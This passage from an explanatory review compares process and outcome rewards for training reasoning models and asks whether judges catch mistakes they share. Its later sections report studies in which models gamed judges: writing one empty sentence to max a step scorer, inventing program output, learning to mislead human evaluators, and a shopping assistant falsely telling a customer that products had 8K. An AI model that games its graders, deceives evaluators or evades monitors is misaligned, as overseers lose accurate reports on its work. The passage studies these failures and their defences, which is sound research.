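$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of recorded attempts, |*R*| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage and is large if the strategy often combines situations and actions that rarely occur together in the records. Four times as much data halves the limit. If coverage stays the same, a task with twice as many steps needs eight times as much data for the same precision. This increase is substantial, but it is not exponential in the length of the task, as earlier analyses had suggested it might be.

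This result assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, and that the records cover the situations and actions that matter. The last condition is especially hard to meet with language models. The "situation" is usually all the text so far, so two solutions that begin differently never reach the same situation, and the trick with B and D doesn't work. Jia and colleagues note that the records must then cover whole solutions, which can again become exponentially harder as solutions get longer.

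The sum also fits proofs awkwardly, because one false step can make everything after it worthless. Assigning the entire reward to the last step satisfies the assumption, but then the estimates no longer show where the proof failed.

The theorem concerns data that has already been collected. When a learner must gather its own data by trial and error, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows an exponential gap between outcome-based and per-step feedback. Outcome-based feedback can therefore be as informative as per-step feedback, but only under favourable conditions.

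The most important assumption for sincere mistakes is that Jia's process data contain the *true* reward for each step, so the theorem compares two error-free records. If the step rewards came instead from judges who share a false belief, more of those rewards would only make the learner more confident in that belief. True total rewards would be evidence against it, even if learning from them is slow and inefficient.

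### Why one leading developer chose results

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried PRMs while building a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists them among the project's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. (Lightman's team had avoided this problem by training their model to write one step per line.) Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, because models may label steps poorly and human labelling does not scale. Finally, the developers write that a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" once a model trains against it, and that retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation and complicates the rest of the training.

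In their experience, a process reward model was good at ranking finished solutions, the task Lightman's team had set it, but its benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the added computation. They instead trained reasoning using fixed rules for checking answers and language models that compared an answer with a known correct one. They say this works best for short, well-defined answers and poorly for open-ended writing.

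These are engineering reasons, and only one of them, the difficulty of judging steps, has much to do with false beliefs. Still, the choice removes one way a judge's mistakes could enter training. It also removes the direct check on reasoning, and it doesn't settle whether rewarding right answers can improve reasoning that nobody inspects.

### Does rewarding answers improve the reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct final answers encourages correct reasoning, on average. The training method they analyse samples a group of solutions to one question and gives each a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. It then measures how far each reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. This number, called the advantage, determines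 how strongly training encourages or discourages that solution.

Let *p* be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{flawed: }\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

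Outcome-based training favours sound reasoning without checking the reasoning itself, as long as the success rate of sound solutions (α) exceeds that of flawed ones (β). Suppose 40% of solutions are sound, and sound solutions succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones 30%. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.54. The average advantage, normalised by the standard deviation of the rewards, is about +0.72 for sound solutions and −0.48 for flawed ones, so sound reasoning should become more common.

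That result holds only on average. In the same example, a third of the right answers come from flawed reasoning, and each receives the same encouragement (+0.92) as a right answer with a sound argument. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption can fail. If a bias from earlier training happens to produce right answers, the method may reinforce it. The inequality could reverse if the answer key contained the mistake. If the "right" answer followed from a false premise, with α at 30% and β at 90% as a result, the average advantages would be −0.76 for sound reasoning and +0.51 for flawed reasoning, and training would teach the false premise.

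Wen's team ran the experiments in response to a claim that this kind of training only makes a model faster at finding answers it could already reach. The evidence for the claim came from Pass@*K*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts has the right answer. With enough attempts, the untrained model catches up with the trained one and can overtake it. Wen's team suspected that some of these right answers were lucky guesses, so they introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@*K*, which requires at least one attempt to have both a right answer and correct reasoning.

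They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training. On AIME 2024 and 2025, two sets of problems from a demanding American maths contest, the trained model scored higher on the stricter measure at every *K* up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, whose problems the untrained model could already solve in a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training did not improve the results.

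When the team repeated the training, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose slowly from the earliest steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Someone checking only the answers would have thought the model had nothing left to learn from these questions.

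A smaller language model judged the reasoning, because checking so many solutions by hand would have been impractical. It examined each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems. Repeated checks don't remove the judge's systematic errors, and because it was also built on a Qwen model, it may have learned some of the same falsehoods as the models it was judging.

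### A small comparison from 2026

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, also used GSM8K, training a model of only half a billion parameters with different mixtures of process and outcome rewards. The model answered 63.73% of problems correctly after training with process rewards alone, compared with 53.75% for outcome rewards alone and 33.13% before training. An even mixture gave 57.40%. A mixture of 10% process and 90% outcome rewards gave 49.30%, less than outcome rewards alone, though each figure comes from a single training run.

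A program calculated the process reward by comparing the number in each step with the calculations in a reference solution and rewarding the share that matched, so no judgement was involved. Checking every step against a reference tied the process reward to known correct answers even more firmly than in the earlier experiments, but a valid alternative method could receive less reward.

The results conflict with the abstract's claim that process rewards also produced more valid steps. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 60% for a model trained on a mixture of 90% process and 10% outcome rewards. The process-trained model wrote long solutions that sometimes repeated themselves or contradicted an earlier line. Matching individual numbers evidently improved its answers but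 did not make its arguments coherent. These results are a reason to define process rewards carefully, but with one run per condition and so few questions, they do not firmly rank the methods.

### Forecasters who answered for their reasons or their results

The maths experiments could not test judges who lacked the answers. A large experiment on people came closer, because its questions were about events that had not happened yet. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015, in the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The 1,850 volunteers estimated the probabilities of events such as a North Korean missile test or a case of Ebola in the European Union. They could revise their estimates on each of the 137 questions until it closed.

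All the forecasters in the main experiment took the same 90-minute course in good forecasting practice, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. Forecasters in one group were accountable only for accuracy, those in another only for process, and those in a hybrid group for both, with equal weight in their scores.

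Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, including how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they cited. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who read each written explanation without seeing the probability attached. Like the doctors who found the case for encainide convincing, they had to judge an argument without knowing the outcome. About eleven people, on average, rated each explanation for its usefulness and for how well it applied the course's principles.

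The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew over the season.

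Among individual forecasters, those accountable for process were only slightly less accurate than those accountable for outcomes, and the researchers found no significant difference between the outcome and hybrid groups. The gap between the groups' averaged forecasts was larger. Because averaging removes scattered errors, that gap probably reflects mostly errors that members of a group shared.

Members of the process group learned how each question turned out, but they received no accuracy scores until the season was over and earned nothing for accuracy. The advice they were given was not bad, since people in all three groups who reported using the recommended practices more frequently made better forecasts. The researchers accept that a different process score might have worked better. Questions with clear answers every few days are also unusually good for learning from results.

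Accountability for process did make forecasters more persuasive, which helped them share what they knew. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of their encounters with the process group's explanations, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation.

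## Can a judge of reasoning notice a mistake it shares?

The forecasters' peers rated each explanation before anybody knew how the question would turn out. Supervisors of AI systems are often in the same position, and a short argument suggests that they will then miss sincere mistakes:

1. Process supervision rewards reasoning that the judge endorses.
2. A judge endorses reasoning that follows from what it believes.
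3. The judge and the system hold the same false belief.

If all three statements are true, the judge endorses reasoning that follows from the false belief, and training rewards it.

The statement that process supervision rewards what the judge endorses is nearly true by definition. But an answer key can make a judge reject a step it would otherwise have approved, and a reward model may come to score reasoning differently from the judge it imitates, especially once another model trains against it. The other two statements are more doubtful.

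### What a judge can find without knowing the truth

A judge's beliefs may conflict, so it doesn't have to endorse everything that follows from one of them. When they do conflict, it can notice that something is wrong without knowing the right answer.

In the problem about Alice's and Bob's bags, the faulty solution counted one favourable pair of moves for each colour. A judge that found this convincing could try the same reasoning on two bags that each hold a single red ball. Alice has one ball to move and Bob then has two to choose from, so there are two possible pairs of moves. The faulty method would count one of them as favourable and give a probability of 1/2. But each bag is certain to end up with one red ball, so the probability is 1. The judge would then know that the method is wrong, though it might still not know that the answer for five colours is 1/3.

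Small steps can also expose a premise that a whole argument hides. "Encainide suppresses the extra heartbeats associated with sudden death, so it should save lives" sounds reasonable as a single sentence. Written out, it needs at least four claims:

- Patients with frequent extra beats die more often.
- The extra beats help to cause those deaths.
- Encainide suppresses the beats.
- Encainide does no harm that outweighs the benefit.

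A cardiologist who was sure that the beats caused deaths could still have checked the evidence for that claim, and would have found that earlier trials of such drugs had shown no benefit.

A lot therefore depends on what the supervisor asks. "Is this step true?" would have got a yes from most cardiologists in 1987. "What evidence supports this step?" might have revealed the gap to the same people. The trouble is that most true premises also appear in arguments without any evidence attached, and a judge who demands it for all of them will reject a great deal of sound work. In practice people ask for evidence where they feel some doubt, which is just what a shared belief takes away. (Debate, in which one model argues against another, is partly an attempt to supply the missing doubt.)

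Consistency checks can also miss mistakes, because false beliefs can be consistent with each other. A judge who had learned one of the false maths rules from Krestnikov's experiment could test it on case after case and find no contradiction.

### Experts before and after the results

Research proposals are a useful test of judgement without results, because experts can rate a plan and somebody can then carry it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts in an earlier study had rated the ideas without knowing whether a human or the AI had written them.

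The team then recruited 43 researchers, let them choose topics, and randomly assigned each an idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their assigned ideas and wrote short papers on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. 58 expert reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, out of 10, were as follows:

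| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their final scores were lower. The AI scores fell significantly more on every measure, though with so few ideas, the final gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

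The experts' predictions of effectiveness were about right, on average, for the human ideas but nearly two points too high for the AI ideas. A supervisor could not have corrected this by subtracting the same amount from every score, because the error depended on who had written the idea, which the experts didn't know. Adding reviewers at the proposal stage would not have averaged the error out either, because it went in one direction. The early scores were also poor predictors of the later scores for individual ideas. The correlation was weak in most cases, and it was moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas.

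The reviewers' comments suggest why. Many had rated a proposal on the assumption that it would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." That reviewer knew the question was open, which isn't quite the same as sharing a false belief with the AI. After the experiments, reviewers complained about missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs. Reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked these weaknesses, though a careful reader could have spotted some of them in the plan. Seeing results apparently made people read the reasoning more critically as well.

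One rival explanation is that the researchers carried out the AI ideas less faithfully. In six cases, they used a cheaper automatic evaluation instead of the proposed study with human raters. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

### Can AI models stand in for the experts?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make this kind of judgement about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the one that the researcher preferred.

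The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. All the other models scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time.

Part of Fable 5's failure was systematic. It matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched them on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, where guessing would average 9. Models' written justifications show that they often focused on how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models did 17 percentage points better on those 18 pairs.

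The human figure of 77% comes from pairs that were chosen because researchers were likely to agree about them. Before discussion, two researchers agreed about which proposal was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion they agreed 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time on judgements they made with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs with a large difference in score raised agreement further. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

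More importantly, the expert labels are opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals. A model that identified a flaw all the researchers had missed would lose marks for it. The experts in Si's study preferred the AI ideas until somebody tried them, and a model trained to match such experts would have learned the same preference.

### How often do judges repeat a system's errors?

When the judge is an AI, researchers can partly measure whether it shares the false beliefs of the system it judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question has three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if their errors were random. On another leaderboard,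 with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

These figures are much higher than the 9.6% overlap Tan and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. The 9.6% is a share of all the first model's consistent errors, including those on questions the second model answered correctly. The 60% figure excludes those questions.

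The risk that a judge will approve a mistake it shares depends on how often the judge is wrong, as well as how often its errors match the system's. Suppose a judge solves every question itself, accepts any answer that matches its own, and is wrong on half the questions that the system gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge will approve 30% of the system's wrong answers. If each question had three wrong options and their errors matched only by chance, it would approve about 17%.

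Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated judges of this kind with the leaderboard data. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it gave no credit for right answers to questions it had itself got wrong. So a judge's mistake does damage even when the system it judges doesn't share it. In 1987, a model that expressed doubt about encainide would probably have lost reward.

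More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake, and this should happen more often with better models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

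$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here *c*_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probability that each model assigns to each option, and *c*_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so *c*_exp is about 0.653. If the models instead agree 75% of the time, κ is about 0.28. A κ of zero would mean that they agreed no more often than independent models would.

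The researchers gave nine models no answer key and had them judge other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The judged models' accuracy explains some of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

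Neither study compares judges of written reasoning. Goel and colleagues say that doing so would require a way to measure similarity between free-form texts, and they suggest studying process supervision in later work. A judge that reads each step might catch an error it would have made on its own, as in the example with the single red balls, or it might find the argument convincing.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of a shared fault more directly. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it came from and caught the other one. A set of 20 models with secret words showed the same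 pattern. A fixation isn't a false belief, and these oracles don't judge arguments. But each oracle could find the other model's fixation, so general incompetence doesn't explain why it missed its own.

### Would a different judge help?

If a judge is likely to miss faults that it shares, one remedy is to use a judge from another model family. The leaderboard data suggest that this helps somewhat. In the larger set, an average pair of models with different makers and different architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions that both got wrong. Sharing a maker added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Changing both would therefore reduce the rate of matching wrong answers from roughly 54% to 40%, which is still three times the chance rate. In the smaller set, sharing a maker added only 2 points.

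Differences between models are also useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones and found that the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two models' errors had been less similar before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. A weaker model can apparently help train a stronger one if it has knowledge that the stronger one lacks.

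AI reviewers may still share habits that human experts lack. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written paper reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

Human specialists learned their subjects differently from AI models, so their errors might overlap less with a model's. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of long arguments with known errors in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. It compares how well experts and AI models found the errors.

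The experts' success depended heavily on the field. Programmers correctly judged 98% of computer programs, but the annotators for that dataset had to supply test cases with their verdicts, so they were partly checking results. In Lojban, an expert caught 87% of the flawed sentences and did better overall than every model tested. Medicine was much harder. Most of the questions were ones that a version of GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and a clinician who judged its arguments approved 92% of the sound ones but caught only 44% of the flawed ones.

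A supervisor who wants to correct a false premise needs a judge who can point to it, but a judge may correctly reject an argument without finding the mistake. The clinician's explanation matched the known error in only 34% of the flawed medical arguments. In programming, experts identified the error in 60% of the faulty explanations that reached the wrong verdict about a program, compared with 26% of those that reached the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues caution that the experts often disagreed about the faulty explanations with right verdicts, so some may not have one clear error to find.

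The medical results can't show how often specialists share a sincere mistake. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians who reviewed them chose the official answer. The researchers set those questions aside as unreliable, because the clinicians or the official answer might have been wrong, or British and American practice might have differed. That was sensible for a benchmark, but it would also have removed questions where both clinicians shared a mistake. In the heart-drug case, specialists themselves held the false belief.

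Another option is for the reviewer to answer the question independently, without seeing the system's argument, so that the argument can't persuade them. There is weak evidence from the medical data that this could matter. Clinicians could read the model's reasoning, and one of them agreed with its answer on 69% of the first 149 questions. The researchers then told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. Over the remaining 170, that clinician's agreement with the model fell to 58%, and agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, as a group, did not change. The evidence is weak because this was a warning rather than a blind review, and the two batches contained different questions.

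Hiding the argument from a reviewer doesn't correct a belief the reviewer already holds. The simulated judges in the leaderboard study never saw an argument, and they accepted wrong answers because they had given the same ones. Hiding the argument also keeps the reviewer from noticing that the premise is unsupported. Reviewers could regain that chance by answering first and reading the argument afterwards, but a cardiologist who did this in 1987 would probably have recommended suppressing the extra heartbeats and then read an argument for doing the same.

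## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a judge of its reasoning?

Every judge misses some mistakes. When developers use a judge's scores as a reward, training changes which mistakes remain. Suppose a model makes 100 recurring mistakes and the judge catches 80. Training penalises those 80 until the model stops making them. The judge then reports almost nothing wrong, but the model still makes the 20 mistakes that the judge misses.

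The model has improved, because 80 mistakes are gone, but the supervisor can no longer use the judge's reports to estimate how many mistakes there are. Before training, a supervisor who knew that the judge notices 80% of mistakes could work out from its 80 reports that there were about 100. After training, the same calculation gives about zero, although about 20 remain.

Continued training can add mistakes of this kind. Suppose the model picks up 50 new recurring mistakes. The judge notices 80% of them, as before, so training removes 40 and leaves 10.

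| | Before training | After training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring mistakes | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Mistakes the judge notices | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistakes the judge misses | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The number of mistakes is 50% higher than in the middle column, but the judge's reports have not changed. A second judge not used in training might detect the increase. It would report 24 of the 30 mistakes if it caught 80% of them regardless of how the first judge rated them, but none if it held the same beliefs as the first judge.

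In this example the new mistakes arise by accident, but training can also favour them. If a judge approves false answers to some question more often than true ones, perhaps because they sound more definite, the false answers will become more common, just as they would with a faulty answer key. (A false belief that appears in every answer gets no advantage either way, so training simply leaves it in place.)

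### Errors that a model can learn

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score}=\text{true quality}+\text{bias}+\text{noise}.$$

Noise in the judge's scores mostly cancels out over many examples, but bias, such as a preference for long answers, remains, and a model can learn to exploit it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, deliberately introducing random or systematic errors into the checker that graded the answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly affected final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, the models learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, the checker was rewarding nearly all their wrong answers, and learning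 stalled. When it rewarded any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write something resembling a program and invent its output, and their accuracy collapsed.

A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm in training than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it made fewer errors at the start. Both checkers marked final answers, but a judge of reasoning can also make one-sided errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

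In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with an AI judge scoring each answer against a checklist. A panel of three stronger models from different companies marked the same answers but had no influence on training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the checklist items for which the model had newly earned credit from the judge and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

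With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected most of what the judge counted as new progress. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes the training judge's scores continuing to rise while a better judge's scores start to fall.

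A stronger judge helped a great deal. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended. But strong models that compared whole answers without a checklist preferred the ones the model gave before training. After training, its answers were more complete but less factually correct. The panel's verdicts are also opinions, so none of these figures would include a mistake that the judge and the whole panel shared.

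### Training on step scores

These judges marked whole answers. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested PRMs, which score each step, first by editing solutions to see how the scores changed. One PRM, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. The other, from the Qwen family, looks for the first wrong step. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the average changes were as follows:

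| Change to the solution or question | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded, reasoning unchanged | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs ignored rewording, as they should. Neither reliably lowered its score when the solution belonged to a different question. (The paper's text credits Skywork with catching these swaps and Qwen with missing them, but the averages show a larger drop for Qwen.)

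Skywork's weak response to false assumptions matters most for sincere mistakes, because a judge has to check the premise to catch one. The weak response may be partly reasonable, though. In the researchers' example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, and the calculation then continues. If the assumption doesn't change the answer, a PRM that predicts success should barely lower its score.

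Next, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME contest, using a PRM's score as the only reward. With a small Skywork PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The abstract's figures, rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%, combine the two runs.

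The models had learned different ways to score well. The one trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate but wrong solutions, while the one trained on Qwen's always wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stopped. That sentence contains no wrong step, so a PRM that only detects wrong steps has nothing to penalise.

To find out what Skywork was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained model's solutions to 2025 problems and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained model's 0.641 and the reworded versions 0.472. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so 43% of the gain depended on style. The researchers attribute the rest to content. But accuracy on the training problems had barely moved, so much of that content was probably not better mathematics and may only have looked to the PRM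 more like a good solution.

This was one small model, trained on few problems with PRMs from two families. It could solve almost none of the problems to begin with, which left very little correct reasoning for a PRM to reward. Uesato's team got much better results from training on a PRM's scores, but on grade-school problems that their model could mostly solve. But difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because Gupta and Joshi list a case in which a small model trained on a PRM's scores fell from 71% to 31% accuracy on the same collection of grade-school problems.

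### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in people. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the main task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right.

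People approved of the model's answers more often after training, but its accuracy hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On a programming task, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests, this share rose from 30% to 48%. Before training, the model sometimes argued for both answers at once or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. A model trained on true correctness instead misled people much less.

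In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later failed to reproduce part of this. They found that the reward model had never received the stories, and that the model in training received only a short opening excerpt of each. In 86–88% of cases, that excerpt did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

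The failed replication covered only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. The original researchers defended the missing information in their setup as realistic, since people with little time cannot check everything either. But their paper had presented the setup as standard training. The failed replication is good evidence that training on approval can improve accuracy when the model and the reward model both have the relevant facts.

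The original experiment does illustrate what can happen when neither has them. A model in that position can learn only to sound right. A model trained on cardiologists' approval in 1987 could likewise have become much better at arguing for encainide without learning anything about whether the drug worked.

### Persuasive and strategic errors

None of this requires the model to intend to mislead anyone. An error is *persuasive* if the model does not know it is false and training favoured it because judges accept it. An error is *strategic* if the model knows it is false and makes it because it expects the judge to accept it. In the honesty benchmark's notation, a strategic error has *S* ≠ *B*, whereas a persuasive one can have *S* = *B* ≠ *T* and so be a sincere mistake. A judge who reads only the text may reward both equally.

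Reasoning that looks careful can make an error persuasive. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that rebuttals with more reasoning persuaded language models more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct. If such models served as judges, training would favour long arguments, even when the model being trained was sincerely mistaken.

A shopping assistant trained by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, seems closer to strategic error. It could see a table of product features that was hidden from the customer. After training on immediate satisfaction ratings, it told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. The claim contradicted information the model could see, though the researchers didn't test what it believed. By contrast, the model that saw only the start of a story often had no way to know the answer, so it may have been bluffing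 when it invented evidence, without believing its answer was either right or wrong.

Tests with detectors have not settled which kind of error training produces. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a probe that had identified bad programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly (a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing), but it did little better than chance on the model they had trained. That model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, which would make the errors persuasive. Or the probe may not have worked on a model so different from the one it was developed for.

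### Limiting the damage

Developers can retrain a judge once they know what fools it, as Lightman's team did over ten rounds. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, retraining cut the judge's average number of wrong approvals during training from 655 to 42. A new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Retraining also depends on someone discovering that the judge approved something false. If everyone involved believes one of the 20 surviving mistakes, nobody will label it for the next judge to learn from.

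A second defence changes how a PRM's step scores combine into a reward. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes models that, when trained on the sum of the scores, learned to write "thinking" steps without solving anything. Suppose one solution has ten filler steps scored 0.9 and one wrong step scored 0.1, while a correct solution has four steps scored 0.95. The padded solution totals 9.1 and the correct one 3.8. If the reward is instead the lowest step score, the padded solution gets 0.1 and the correct one 0.95. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) cites evidence that using the lowest score substantially reduces reward hacking.

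Scoring a solution by its weakest step doesn't prevent every kind of reward hacking. Tiwari and colleagues used this rule in the Qwen run, and the model still learned to write one empty sentence. The rule also doesn't help when the PRM accepts a false premise, because the premise gets a high score and some other step is the weakest.

Another option is to show evaluators the consequences of an answer before they rate it. In the shopping experiment, immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered real usefulness, until customers were worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. When evaluators first saw a simulated result of the purchase, both rose. Most of these evaluators were language models, though a study with human participants also favoured the method. A simulation can only draw on what the simulator has learned, so one based on what cardiologists believed in 1987 would have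 wrongly shown encainide saving patients' lives.

Developers can also put less pressure on a model to satisfy the judge during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that penalties had to be strong enough to discourage bad behaviour, but frequent or heavy penalties were more likely to teach a model to evade the check. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

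Stopping training early is a simple way to reduce the pressure. In the medical run with the weak judge, stopping at step 200 would have kept the model at its best HealthBench score. The training judge's scores didn't show when to stop, because they kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the model itself. They measured how likely it was, without seeing the checklist, to write the answers it gave when it could see the checklist. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. It can show that a model has stopped learning what the checklist requires, but not that the checklist is wrong.

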